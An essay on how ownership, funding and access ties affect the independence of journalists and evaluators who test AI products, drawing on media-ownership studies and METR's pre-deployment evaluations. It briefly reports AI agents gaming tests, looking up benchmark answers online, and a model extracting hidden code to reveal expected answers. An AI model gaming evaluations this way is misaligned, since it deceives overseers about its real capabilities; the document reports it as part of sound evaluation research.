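# Ownership conflicts and the independence of journalists and evaluators who test AI products

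## Who tests AI products and what independence means

In outside testing of AI, people who do not work for a company assess its AI models. The developer, the company that builds and sells a model, also tests it and usually reports the results in a system card, a document released with the model that describes its tests and risks. But buyers, regulators and ordinary users have reason to want a second opinion. Most of them cannot check for themselves whether a model writes secure code or gives sound medical advice, so they rely on published scores. Investors watch the same scores, as Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, and tend to fund developers that score well.

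Newspapers, university labs and specialist organizations test AI products, and many of them depend on developers in some way. A developer or one of its investors may own the tester, pay it, sponsor its research, or decide whether it can access the model. Lawmakers have started to take an interest in who does this testing. Illinois passed a law in 2026 that will require yearly outside audits of the largest developers from 2028, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). Such a law will do little good if the auditors are biased towards the companies they audit.

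### Three kinds of tester

The *Washington Post* ran a typical newspaper test in June 2026. For *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) put more than two dozen political questions written by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford to the models behind the main chatbots, and asked for answers of no more than 30 words. A reporter then sorted the answers by hand by whether they gave a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments 80 percent of the time, while Google's Gemini offered both sides in more than 90 percent of its answers. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that 43 percent of answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 were exclusively left-leaning. The *Post* has a content partnership with OpenAI, which its article mentioned.

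University labs more often publish benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing models. A group led from Princeton built a common system for running other people's benchmarks on AI agents, which are models that act on a user's behalf by browsing websites or editing code. The group's paper, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), reports 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. The group also read the logs with the help of a language model and found that some agents looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task, and some paid for flights with the wrong credit card.

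Third-party evaluators are organizations outside the developer that test its models or check its safety claims. METR, a nonprofit, is one of the best known. Testing a model before its public release, called pre-deployment testing, requires the developer's permission. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way and reported the results in June 2026 (METR, 2026). OpenAI supplied the model, a variant of it, its raw written-out reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR concluded that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible.

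### Where a tie can enter

All three testers had to choose a product, get access to it, design or borrow tasks, score the results and publish them. A tie to a developer can affect any of these steps.

The need for developers' permission already limits which AI products evaluators test. METR's page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models since 2023 and marks whether the developer took part in each. Twelve were partnerships, all on OpenAI or Anthropic models. The three reports with no company involvement cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download. A newspaper owned by an AI investor would face a different temptation, to leave that investor's chatbot out of a comparison or not run the comparison at all. Sometimes the developer chooses what is tested. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026),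 Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LM Arena, a public leaderboard, that differed substantially from the version it released.

Testers get different levels of access to AI products. The *Post* could query models through an API, the paid connection that developers sell to programmers. METR (2026) got pre-release API access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days under an unpaid agreement. Testers who cannot afford a large bill often rely on free credits. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a Taiwanese benchmark, ran four Gemini models on credits from a Google programme that also recognises one of the benchmark's makers as an expert, and it discloses both facts. Such credits create a difficulty even when testers act in good faith, because a provider can decline to renew them, and a lab that plans to test next year's models knows it.

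A tie to an AI company can also bias a test through the design of its tasks, which is less visible. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote problems for it did not know this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Small design choices can also change a ranking. Kapoor and colleagues found that one benchmark told agents not to guess, and that this instruction lowered the accuracy of some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, because they held back answers they had found. That was presumably an accident, but a tester who favoured one model could do the same on purpose, and few readers would notice.

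Testers also have considerable discretion in scoring. METR's usual measure is the time horizon, roughly the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on many of the tasks, for example by extracting hidden code that gave away the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, the horizon was about 11 hours. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a very large margin of error, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR published all three numbers and called none of them robust. A less careful tester could have published only one. It isn't obvious which one OpenAI would have preferred, since a long horizon helps sell a model and a short one makes it look less dangerous.

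AI developers can also have a say in what evaluators publish. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on Sol. Anthropic could review and edit the Opus 5.5 summary. It also held a veto over METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, though Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report no redactions and no changes to their conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR had kept the right to tell readers this.

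### Conflict of interest, and what it is not

Someone has a conflict of interest when they owe others an impartial judgment but have a stake that could sway it, whether or not it does. The *Post* had a conflict of interest regarding OpenAI when it published its chatbot test, and it would have had the same one if OpenAI's model had come out best. Saying that someone has a conflict of interest therefore doesn't accuse them of bias.

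Corruption requires a bargain, in which an evaluator gives a favourable finding in return for money or some other reward. The usual rules against it are simple. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), for example, sets a minimum standard under which evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose and manage their conflicts, and take no payment that depends on the outcome. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, endorse the rule on payment but think it too weak on its own. An auditor on a flat fee may still suspect that next year's contract or access depends on this year's findings, and that suspicion can influence the findings without any bargain.

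Evaluators with no stake in the result also make mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues discovered that one of the agent programs they had used was affected by leaked test data, which invalidated its results, and they dropped it from the analysis. Such errors can favour anyone, so they partly cancel out over many tests. Averaging does not remove bias that comes from dependence, because that bias consistently favours the same side.

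A point of view is harder to separate out. The *Post*'s scoring treats an answer that gives both sides as the balanced one, which is why Gemini does well on it. As Schaul acknowledges, many scholars hold that political neutrality is impossible and that a middle position is still a position. Choosing a scoring method like this involves a point of view, but it doesn't require a stake in any company. The same is true of an evaluator who thinks AI is very dangerous, or hardly dangerous at all. Kalkar and colleagues treat political and ideological conflicts separately from financial ones, which seems right because the remedies differ. A tester can sell shares or step aside from a particular case (recusal), but these steps don't remove the tester's opinions, so open methods and a variety of testers are better protection there.

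A stake can bias a tester's judgment in two ways. Bias by commission makes the judgment more favourable than the evidence warrants, for example through a generous score or a softened adjective. Bias by omission keeps an unfavourable test or story from being done or published, or shortens it. Omission is probably the more serious worry for AI testing because it leaves so little evidence. Companies in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had a "silent exit" option, which let them withdraw at any point before approving the use of their non-public information, without the public learning that they had. METR disclosed the option itself and said that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

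### The counterfactual test

A tester is independent in fact if the findings and their publication would have been the same without the tie, and independent in appearance if an informed outsider would have no good reason to suspect that the tie mattered.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol may show that an evaluator can be independent in fact without appearing so. METR says that OpenAI's review was, by informal understanding, for confidentiality, and that METR changed no conclusion, takeaway or tone because of it. If that is accurate, METR was independent in fact as far as the review goes. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information, and METR itself warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Conversely, a reviewer who has no contract with a developer but hopes to work there next year may appear independent but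 not be.

The definition of independence amounts to a counterfactual test of whether the finding or its publication would have differed without the tie, with everything else unchanged. A harsh finding doesn't prove independence. OpenAI's model did worst in the *Post*'s comparison, which makes it hard to believe that the partnership protected OpenAI, but the article could in principle have been even less flattering without the partnership. A favorable finding doesn't prove bias either, since the product may simply be good.

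Outsiders can seldom tell whether a tester's ties to a company changed the findings. They cannot see what the tester would have reported without those ties, and the contracts that would show who could change what are mostly confidential. Brundage and colleagues note that readers usually cannot tell from public information alone whether negative findings were "softened or withheld". The tester may not know either, having never thought of running a test that might embarrass the company. Researchers who depend on a company's infrastructure can feel pressure to avoid certain findings even when no one censors them, as Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*.

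The natural way around this problem is to collect many judgments, some by testers with a tie and some by testers without, and look for a consistent difference. Economists and media researchers have done this with newspapers and their owners. It is harder with AI evaluators because tests done with a tie tend to cover different products from tests done without one. METR's partnership reports all cover American models that it could not have tested early without permission, while its reports without company involvement all cover Chinese models that it could download. If the two groups of reports differ, the cause could be the developers' influence, the depth of access, or the models themselves.

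Because no one can observe what an evaluator would have concluded without ties to the company, most working definitions of independence rely on what an outsider can check. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Adan and colleagues ask whether evaluators can choose their targets without a provider's approval, publish without restriction, keep testing as new models come out, and probe a model hard without risking their access. An outsider could answer many of these questions by reading a contract or a budget, but the answers would show how exposed an evaluator is to influence, not whether it was influenced. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments but accepts access and tokens, the units in which developers meter use of a model, and reasonable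 people could disagree about whether that counts as operational dependence.

### The argument from newspapers to AI testing

People who worry about all this tend to reason, more or less explicitly, as follows:

1. Owners and funders shift the judgments of those who depend on them towards their own interests.
2. Outside testers of AI depend on developers in a similar way.
3. Reputation and competition do not remove the shift.
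4. Therefore AI testing needs structural separation: developers should not own, choose or pay their testers, or control what they publish.

The claim about owners and funders is empirical, and the longest record of evidence on it comes from the news business. Both the size of the shift in coverage and the kind of story it affects matter, because an owner who slants coverage of his own company may not interfere with other stories.

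The claim about dependence relies heavily on the word "similar." A newspaper's owner appoints the editor and sets the budget, whereas no developer can dismiss METR's director. But a newspaper can report on a company without permission, using public records and employees who are willing to talk, while an evaluator can't test an unreleased model unless the developer agrees. So developers have less power than a press owner over the tester's organization, and more over the thing being tested. Findings about newspapers should apply most directly to newspapers' own tests of AI products, and least directly to unpaid nonprofits.

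Reputation is the best reason to doubt the claim that the shift persists. Auditors have little to sell except credibility, and Brundage and colleagues say that their reputations rest almost entirely on the quality and integrity of their work. But an auditor's reputation suffers only if somebody detects a fault, and omissions are hard to detect. Competition helps where rivals can repeat the test. The *Post* put its code online, and Kapoor and colleagues shared all of their logs, so a sceptic can check either. Nobody outside can rerun a test that relied on confidential access. Competition may also hurt if developers choose their testers, because testers would then compete to please them. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms partly to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. The claim therefore looks weaker for products already on sale than for unreleased models.

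Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion follows only if separation works better than milder remedies such as disclosure and recusal, and if its drawbacks don't outweigh its benefits. Those drawbacks could be considerable. Many of the people who know enough to audit a leading developer own shares in one, and Brundage and colleagues concede that excluding them all might leave too few auditors. METR defends its arrangement with OpenAI as a way to try out the mechanics of outside evaluation without the friction of formal oversight.

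## How owners' interests affect news coverage: the evidence

It is hard to measure an owner's effect on a newspaper by comparing papers with different owners, because those papers also have different readers, journalists and tastes. Suppose a newspaper whose parent company makes action films gives those films high marks. The parent may have pressured the critic. But the critic may simply like action films, or the editor may have hired someone who does because the readers do. Only pressure from the parent would be bias, but the high marks are consistent with all three explanations.

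### Ways to isolate an owner's effect

Most studies start with a comparison group, meaning outlets that cover the same events but have no stake in them. A stronger design follows an outlet through a change of owner and sets it beside an outlet that kept its owner. If A is the paper that changes hands and B the one that doesn't, the estimate is

(A after − A before) − (B after − B before).

Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. If politics takes up 30 percent of A's front page before the sale and 45 percent after, while B goes from 60 to 65 percent, the estimated effect is 10 percentage points. Subtracting B's change from A's removes lasting differences between the papers and the effect of any news that affects both equally.

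The method fails if the papers were already becoming more or less alike before the sale. *Who Owns the Online Media?* (2026) applies the idea to pairs of outlets that gain or lose a common owner, so it checks for earlier trends in each pair. Sales also aren't random. A buyer may choose a paper that was about to change anyway, or change it for commercial reasons unrelated to the buyer's other businesses.

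Researchers use matching to account for differences in taste. They compare how an outlet treats its owner's products only with how it treats very similar products from other companies, so that a critic's general fondness for action films isn't mistaken for favouritism.

### The Telecommunications Act of 1996

The Telecommunications Act gave American television stations free use of extra airwaves, which the federal regulator valued at between $11 billion and $70 billion. Critics called this a giveaway and wanted the airwaves auctioned. Many newspapers had parent companies that also owned television stations, and many did not, so researchers could compare the two groups.

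Snider and Page (1997), in *Does Media Ownership Affect Media Stands?*, compared newspaper editorials on free airwaves for broadcasters, published in the first four months of 1996, with the share of each parent company's revenue that came from television. Of the 18 papers that took a position, the 15 whose parents earned less than 20 percent of their revenue from television all opposed free airwaves, and the three whose parents earned more all supported them. If ownership were unrelated to editorial position, the chance of a split this clean would be about 1 in 816.

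That figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Snider and Page acknowledge that the 20 percent line happened to divide the editorials neatly, and that a line at 10 percent would have weakened the result. They also point out that the papers with little television revenue included the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, whose editors may guard their autonomy more closely than editors elsewhere. Prestige could therefore explain part of the pattern. The pattern was weaker among op-eds, the signed opinion pieces that often come from outsiders. Of the 24 papers with little television revenue, 19 leaned against free airwaves, as did three of the five with a lot, and the difference was not statistically significant.

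Gilens and Hertzman (2000), in *Corporate ownership and news bias*, studied news coverage, where one would expect less of the owner's influence than in editorials. They looked at how newspapers reported another part of the same law, which loosened the limits on how many television stations a company could own. Coverage differed substantially between papers whose owners stood to gain from the change and papers whose owners did not.

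Television is harder to study, because every national network wanted the free airwaves. Snider and Page could find no network coverage of the giveaway between mid-1994, when the clause entered the bill, and the day the bill passed. The networks said the subject was too complicated and dull for viewers. But they had run dozens of stories on high-definition television in the preceding years, when the focus was competition with Japan. And between late December 1995 and the start of April 1996, they mentioned another provision of the same law, a chip that lets parents block programmes, on 37 news programmes. CNN, which depended much less on broadcast airwaves, aired criticism of the giveaway.

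The case Snider and Page studied is probably the best-documented example of bias by omission in this literature, though the evidence is circumstantial. It also shows a limit of comparing outlets, which can only detect differences between them. Had Snider and Page compared ABC with NBC, they would have found no difference and might have concluded that ownership didn't matter. When a whole industry shares an interest, the baseline has to be coverage from outside that industry.

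### The Wall Street Journal before and after News Corp

In August 2007 Rupert Murdoch's News Corp agreed to buy Dow Jones, the publisher of the *Wall Street Journal*, from the family that had controlled it since 1902. News Corp also owned a film studio and television channels. Several research groups have used the sale to test whether an owner's interests affect news coverage, and their results vary with what they measured.

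For *Changing Owners, Changing Content*, Archer and Clinton (2017) had coders read every weekday front-page story and unsigned editorial in the *Journal* and the *New York Times* for 2007 and 2008, plus three months of 2004. Political stories rose from 30 to 47 percent of the *Journal*'s front page after the sale, and from 60 to 67 percent of the *Times*'s, so the gap between the papers shrank by about 10 points. The 2008 election doesn't seem to explain this, because a similar change remained when Archer and Clinton removed every story about candidates and campaigns. *USA Today* and the *Washington Post* barely changed over the same period. The share of editorials about politics, already around 80 percent at both the *Journal* and the *Times*, rose by similar amounts.

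This is good evidence that a new owner can change what a newspaper covers. We can learn little about bias from it, since more politics on the front page doesn't obviously favour News Corp. Murdoch may have thought that politics would sell more papers, and Archer and Clinton avoid guessing at his motive.

*Impact of Media Ownership on News Coverage*, published in *Management Science* in 2024, addresses favouritism more directly by measuring the tone of articles about News Corp's competitors. After the sale, the *Journal*'s tone towards them became significantly more negative relative to the *Times*'s, as one would expect if a new owner's business interests influenced coverage. However, the *Times* is itself a rival of the *Journal*, so part of the relative change could have come from a shift in the *Times*'s tone.

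Dow Jones also runs a newswire for traders, and the sale seems not to have changed its coverage. In *Political Affiliation and Media Distrust*, Luo, Manconi and Massa (2026) found no change in the sentiment, amount or language of the newswire's coverage of companies aligned with Republicans or Democrats. Investors nevertheless began to discount it. Share prices responded less than before to favourable stories about Republican-aligned companies and to unfavourable stories about Democratic-aligned ones. So the newswire apparently remained independent, at least on this measure, but looked less independent to investors.

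An owner might influence a newsroom's political alignment but not its coverage of the owner's business interests, or the reverse. Traders also act on newswire stories within minutes and can lose money on slanted ones, so a biased newswire might quickly lose customers.

### Other changes of owner

*Journalist Ideology and the Production of News* (2026) studies many American newspapers that changed hands, rather than the *Journal* alone. It uses the average political slant of a buyer's other outlets as a stand-in for the slant the buyer prefers, and tests whether a newly bought paper moves towards it. It finds no evidence of such movement. The stand-in is imperfect, because a chain's other papers may reflect their own towns more than the owner's opinions, but the result is evidence against the idea that owners routinely impose a political line.

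Some owners change what their outlets report. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, earlier research found that local television stations framed stories more conservatively after the Sinclair group bought them. Sinclair also produced segments centrally and required its stations to run them. A newer study compared stations within the same market and found that coverage of local events and politics fell by about 10 percent at stations that Sinclair acquired. The study tested whether owners save money by sharing national stories between stations. Such a cut may not be meant to protect anyone, but it could still leave a local scandal unreported.

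The purchase that most resembles the situation in AI is that of the *Washington Post* by Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, in 2013. In *The Bezos-Gate*, Weitz, Johren and colleagues (2019) measured the tone of the *Post*'s articles, using the *New York Times* and the *Guardian* as a baseline. All three papers published more about Amazon after the purchase, but the *Post*'s articles became less positive, the opposite of what favouritism would produce. The study is small, and the researchers call it a first step. Amazon was also growing quickly and attracting more criticism everywhere, so the *Post* may have been less harsh than it would have been under another owner, even though its tone became less positive.

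*The truth about covering Amazon for Washington Post* (Roush, 2026) quotes Geoffrey Fowler, a former *Post* technology columnist, as writing that nobody ever told him not to write about Amazon or told him that Bezos was displeased. Fowler adds that this visible independence was useful to the *Post* and possibly to Bezos himself. That is plausible, and it suggests why an owner might leave a prominent critic alone. Fowler's account is weaker evidence about less prominent reporters, or about stories that nobody proposed.

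### Italian newspapers and their industrial owners

A much larger sample of newspapers' coverage of their own owners comes from Italy, where industrial families and business groups control most of the big papers. *Ownership Ties, Conflict of Interest, and the Tone of News* (Bajo, Bigelli and Raimondo, 2020) analysed 123,396 articles that five large newspapers published about listed companies from 2007 to 2011. Nearly 16,000 of the articles were about companies with an ownership tie to the newspaper.

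In May 2010, the carmaker Fiat announced that its monthly sales had fallen by more than a quarter. *La Repubblica* put the fall in its headline, while *La Stampa*, which Fiat controlled, led with rising Fiat sales in Britain and Spain. *La Stampa*'s editors could favor Fiat without stating anything false, by choosing which figures to put first. Anyone who reports a chatbot's results on several tests has the same choice.

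To see whether this was typical, Bajo and colleagues measured the share of words in each article that appeared on a list of negative terms. Their regression adjusted separately for each newspaper, company and year, to account for newspapers that are negative about every company, companies that get bad press everywhere, and years when the whole economy did badly. This let them test whether a newspaper used a smaller share of negative words about a particular company than the newspaper's usual tone and the company's usual coverage would predict.

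When newspapers covered companies they had ties to, the share of negative words was 0.28 percentage points lower, a reduction of about 12 percent relative to the average of 2.24 percent. That is roughly one fewer negative word in an article of average length (340 words). The use of positive words did not change significantly. The effect was larger where the company controlled the newspaper. About 1.8 percent of words were negative in those cases, compared with about 2.1 percent where the company had a tie but no control.

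Bajo and colleagues also found that, among companies with a tie to at least one of the newspapers, the connected newspaper published roughly twice as many articles about a company as an unconnected one did. This is consistent with owners filling their newspapers with good news, but not with owners simply burying bad news.

Ownership hardly changed over the five years, so the study mostly compares newspapers with one another and cannot compare a paper's coverage before and after a sale. A company may also advertise more in the paper it owns. The study adjusts for a company's overall advertising but not for extra advertising in one particular paper, so some of the apparent effect of ownership could be due to advertising.

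Bajo and colleagues also conclude that newspapers with better reputations slant less, but the evidence for this is weaker. *Il Giornale*, a strongly right-wing paper that they rate low on reputation, had by far the largest effect, at 0.74 points. The three papers they rate high had effects of about 0.2 to 0.3 points. But *Il Resto del Carlino*, which they also rate low, showed no significant effect in the same test, so the conclusion depends mostly on *Il Giornale*. The comparison also covers only five newspapers, and the reputation score rests partly on the researchers' own judgment.

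### Reviews of an owner's films

Film reviews are the closest thing in this research to product tests. A critic tries a product and gives a verdict, often on a numerical scale, that may affect sales. Sometimes the same company owns both the critic's outlet and the studio. DellaVigna and Hermle (2014) gathered 540,799 professional reviews of films from 1985 to 2010 for *Does Conflict of Interest Lead to Biased Coverage?* News Corp, which owned the 20th Century Fox studio, also owned eight of the outlets for at least part of that time, including the *New York Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Time Warner, which owned Warner Bros., owned four others, including *Time* magazine and CNN. Another 324 outlets had no known conflict and served as the comparison.

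#### How the matching works

To separate favouritism from taste, DellaVigna and Hermle matched each Fox or Warner film with the most similar films from other companies. They measured similarity using ordinary viewers' ratings on Netflix, Flixster and MovieLens, because genre labels are too crude. Two films counted as similar if the same people liked both and the same people disliked both.

Suppose three viewers give a Fox film 5, 2 and 4 out of 5, and give film A 4, 2 and 4. The differences are 1, 0 and 0, an average of one third of a point. If they give film B 2, 5 and 4, the differences are 3, 3 and 0, an average of 2 points. Film A is the better match because film B appeals to different people, even though its average rating is the same as the Fox film's. In the study, at least 40 viewers had to have rated both films, and the films had to have come out within three years of each other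 and attracted similar numbers of ratings. DellaVigna and Hermle kept the ten closest matches for each film. For the Fox comedy *Black Knight*, these included *Down to Earth* and *Snow Dogs*.

They then compared the scores that News Corp's critics and critics at other outlets gave each group of films. The invented scores below, out of 100, show why the matching matters.

| | News Corp outlet | Other outlets |
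|---|---|---|
| Fox film | 64 | 66 |
| Similar films from other studios | 63 | 65 |
| All films from other studios | 58 | 64 |

When the Fox film is compared with all other films, the News Corp outlet prefers it by 6 points and other outlets by 2, which looks like a bias of 4 points. When it is compared only with similar films, both prefer it by 1 point and the apparent bias disappears, because the News Corp critic in this example likes a kind of film that Fox happens to make.

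#### What the reviews showed

The real data showed much the same pattern. Without matching, News Corp's outlets appeared to favour Fox films by about 2 points out of 100. With matching, the estimated bias was −0.2 points for News Corp and zero for Time Warner. The data ruled out, with 95 percent confidence, a bias of more than 1.9 points at News Corp or 1.7 at Time Warner. One star on a four-star scale is worth 25 points, so a bias of 1.9 points would mean about one undeserved star in every 13 reviews. That is small, but the 1.9-point limit is only just below the 2 points that appeared before matching.

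The matching could also hide influence through hiring. If News Corp had hired critics because they liked Fox's kind of film, their favorable reviews of Fox films would be counted as taste. DellaVigna and Hermle found that News Corp's critics liked similar films from rival studios more than other critics did, but the researchers saw no unusual turnover of critics after outlets changed owners, which makes deliberate hiring less likely.

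They also looked for bias that an average might hide. The owner's films with large budgets or good reviews elsewhere, for which an extra star might sell more tickets, did not get systematically more favorable treatment. Editors did not assign the owner's films to more generous critics. One of the 12 critics, at *TV Guide*, showed a statistically significant bias, but 12 separate tests at the usual threshold would produce at least one false positive nearly half the time.

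Films are unusually well suited to studying omission because researchers can use a complete list of films to see which ones an outlet ignored. An outlet could help its owner without inflating any score by reviewing the studio's good films and skipping the bad ones. DellaVigna and Hermle tested whether outlets favored good films more strongly when choosing among their owner's films than when choosing among others. Overall, they found no such difference. *Time* was more likely to review Warner films that other critics had liked, but this looks like an editorial habit, because it had chosen films in a similar way before it shared an owner with Warner Bros. and it treated Fox films similarly.

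The last test concerned Rotten Tomatoes, a website that collects reviews and labels each one "fresh" or "rotten". News Corp owned it from September 2005 to January 2010. When a critic gave no score, the site's staff read the review and chose the label themselves, much as the *Washington Post*'s reporter later sorted chatbots' answers by hand. Few readers would have known who owned the site, and a generous label on an ambiguous review would have been hard to spot. DellaVigna and Hermle compared the labels with the scores that a rival site, Metacritic, gave the same reviews. They found no detectable effect of News Corp's ownership on the labels for Fox films, and could rule out an increase of more than 0.6 percentage points in the chance of a "fresh" label.

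#### Why different versions report different results

Accounts of this study sometimes contradict one another because it changed over several years. Good Authority, a political science blog, quoted a 2011 draft by DellaVigna and Alec Kennedy in which News Corp's outlets favoured Fox films by 2.3 points. Time Warner's outlets showed no such bias, though CNN.com and *Time* did show bias by omission. The draft suggested that outlets might use one kind of bias as a substitute for the other.

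The apparent News Corp bias disappeared when the 2014 version added the matching. DellaVigna and Hermle reran the earlier kind of analysis, removing films in stages, and found that most of the difference came from including films unlike any the two studios made. The 2014 version also added the check on *Time*'s earlier reviewing habits, which removed the main evidence of omission.

The final version, DellaVigna and Hermle (2017), appeared in the *Review of Economic Studies* and keeps these conclusions. In the raw comparison, News Corp's outlets rated Fox films more highly than films from other studios, but the matched comparison shows no evidence of bias at either company, by commission or by omission. Someone who cites the study for a small bias at News Corp is citing either the 2011 draft or the raw comparison. DellaVigna and Hermle also became more cautious about why they found no bias.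 In 2014 they credited the outlets' concern for their reputation, while in 2017 they discuss that explanation alongside the way conglomerates are organized and the low returns from bias.

### Does reputation explain the film result?

If reputation explains the result, a newspaper that inflated its reviews of its owner's films would lose its readers' trust, and that would cost the owner more than the bias earned.

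DellaVigna and Hermle estimate roughly how much News Corp could gain from an extra star in the *New York Post*'s reviews of Fox films. If the star persuaded 1 percent of the paper's 500,000 readers to see a film, the studio would gain 5,000 viewers. Each would be worth about $8, including later sales and television rights, for a total of $40,000. An extra star for each of the 448 Fox films released between 1993 and 2010 would have earned nearly $20 million. If News Corp gave up that money to protect the *Post*'s reputation, the reputation must have been worth more than that to the company.

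The calculation holds only if concern for reputation prevented bias. Forty thousand dollars per film is very little for a company the size of News Corp, and perhaps nobody there thought it worth trying to influence a review. The critic and editor would not have received any of the money. The Rotten Tomatoes result also doesn't fit the argument well, because reputation should restrain bias least where the public doesn't know about the tie and can't easily check the verdict, but there was no bias there either. Low returns, or the distance between a studio and a website's staff, may have mattered at least as much as reputation.

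### Why the results differ across studies

In *Does Media Ownership Matter for Journalistic Content?* (2025), Theine, Bartsch and Tröger reviewed 56 studies, and the vast majority found that ownership affects content. But a change in the amount of political news or a cut in local reporting counts as an effect, and neither shows that owners get more favorable coverage of their products. Studies that find no effect may also be harder to publish.

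Differences in the money at stake are one likely reason for the mixed results. Television companies stood to gain airwaves worth billions, while a film review was worth thousands. Snider and Page warn against generalizing from the television case because it is so extreme. Favourable coverage can also benefit a company through investors, not only customers. *The Spillover Effect of Media Ownership on Mainstream Media Discourse* (Yu, 2025) argues that Chinese companies have strong incentives to inflate their favourable coverage because it attracts small investors. An Italian industrial group could hope for the same benefit.

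In Italy, the slant was larger where the company controlled the newspaper than where it only held shares. DellaVigna and Hermle note that studies of advertising tend to find more bias, perhaps because advertisers pay the newspaper directly, while the profits from a successful film go to the shareholders of a distant parent company. That can't be the whole explanation, since Italian coverage was slanted even though the benefits went to the owner there too.

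Bias is easier to see when rival reviewers rate the same product. The films in the study had about 46 reviews each on average, most of them convertible to the same scale, so a critic who gave every Fox film an extra star would have stood out. The tone of business stories is much harder to compare, because two reporters may legitimately choose different facts. This could explain why there is evidence of slant in the wording of Italian business news but not in the star ratings of American critics.

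Funding and audience may matter more than any of this. *How Media Ownership Matters* (Benson, Hessérus and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 50 news outlets in the United States, Sweden and France. It argues that the form of ownership interacts with the source of funding and the target audience to affect how far coverage promotes the owner's economic interests. The media researcher Ville Manninen concludes from this that a paper owned by a very rich technology entrepreneur can keep losing money as long as it pleases its owner. Such a paper would have less to fear from losing readers' trust, which weakens the argument from reputation when the owner is an AI investor.

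### Which of these conditions hold for AI product tests

An owner probably gains much more from a biased AI test than from a biased film review. A film ticket is a single cheap purchase, while a company that picks a chatbot for its staff may pay for years, and investors also watch test scores. But one newspaper's comparison may not change many of these decisions, and an owner with a small stake in a developer would receive only a small part of the gain. The incentive to bias a test is strongest when the tester's owner controls a developer or has a large part of its wealth in one.

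Chatbots that anyone can use have many rival testers, so readers could notice if a newspaper ranked its owner's chatbot first and every other outlet ranked it fifth. But AI testers, unlike film critics, rarely review the same thing. They choose their own questions, settings and scoring rules, and the model may change between tests. Two honest tests can therefore disagree widely, which makes a biased one harder to spot. Shared benchmarks reduce this problem by fixing the tasks and the scoring scale.

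Anyone who sees a film can judge whether the critic was fair, and a user can judge whether a chatbot writes a decent letter. But users can't judge whether the chatbot would help someone make a weapon or whether its code has subtle security flaws. If the model is unreleased, outsiders can't repeat the tests either, and there may be only one or two testers to compare. Tests of unreleased models therefore meet none of the conditions that made bias in film reviews easy to detect.

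Omission would be hard to detect even for public products. Researchers could list the main chatbots, as DellaVigna and Hermle listed films, and check whether a newspaper leaves its owner's chatbot out of comparisons, but they would have no list of the tests the newspaper considered and dropped, or ran and never published. A chatbot also has many more qualities to test than a film, so a tester could always include the owner's product and still avoid the one question on which it does badly.

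## AI companies and their investors as owners of news outlets

An owner's gain from friendly AI coverage depends largely on how much of the developer he owns. Suppose an outlet's coverage adds $1 billion to a developer's market value. If the developer owns the outlet, its shareholders keep the full amount. If the outlet's owner holds 10 percent of a technology company that holds 15 percent of the developer, his share is 1.5 percent, or $15 million. Owners can also gain through contracts, since a company that rents computers to developers profits when they grow. OpenAI, which owns a talk show, has the most direct interest. The interests of Jeff Bezos and the Ellison family are less direct but very large, and Marc Benioff, who owns *TIME*, probably has the least to gain.

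### OpenAI's purchase of TBPN

In April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, the Technology Business Programming Network, a live talk show about technology companies that streams for three hours every weekday. Two former entrepreneurs, John Coogan and Jordi Hays, started it in 2024. It reaches only about 70,000 viewers an episode, but many of them run or fund technology companies. The *Financial Times* put the price in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars. OpenAI had just raised money at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN*. If the price was $250 million, OpenAI would recover it if the show raised the company's value by 0.03 percent.

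OpenAI (2026) announced the deal in a message to staff from Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business. Simo promised that TBPN would keep choosing its own guests and making its own editorial decisions, and said the agreement explicitly protects this. But she also wrote that the hosts would help with OpenAI's marketing outside the show, and that TBPN would report to Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer. Lehane is a political strategist whose job includes protecting OpenAI's public standing. Transformer's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* describes his part in building up Silicon Valley's lobbying. A month after the purchase, he warned about the political danger of unpopular AI in an interview for Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI* (2026).

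OpenAI also decided to close TBPN's advertising business. The business had brought in about $5 million in 2025, and the team expected more than $30 million in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage*. Advertisers can pressure a show too, but they gave TBPN income that OpenAI didn't control and gave the hosts a financial reason to keep viewers who dislike promotion.

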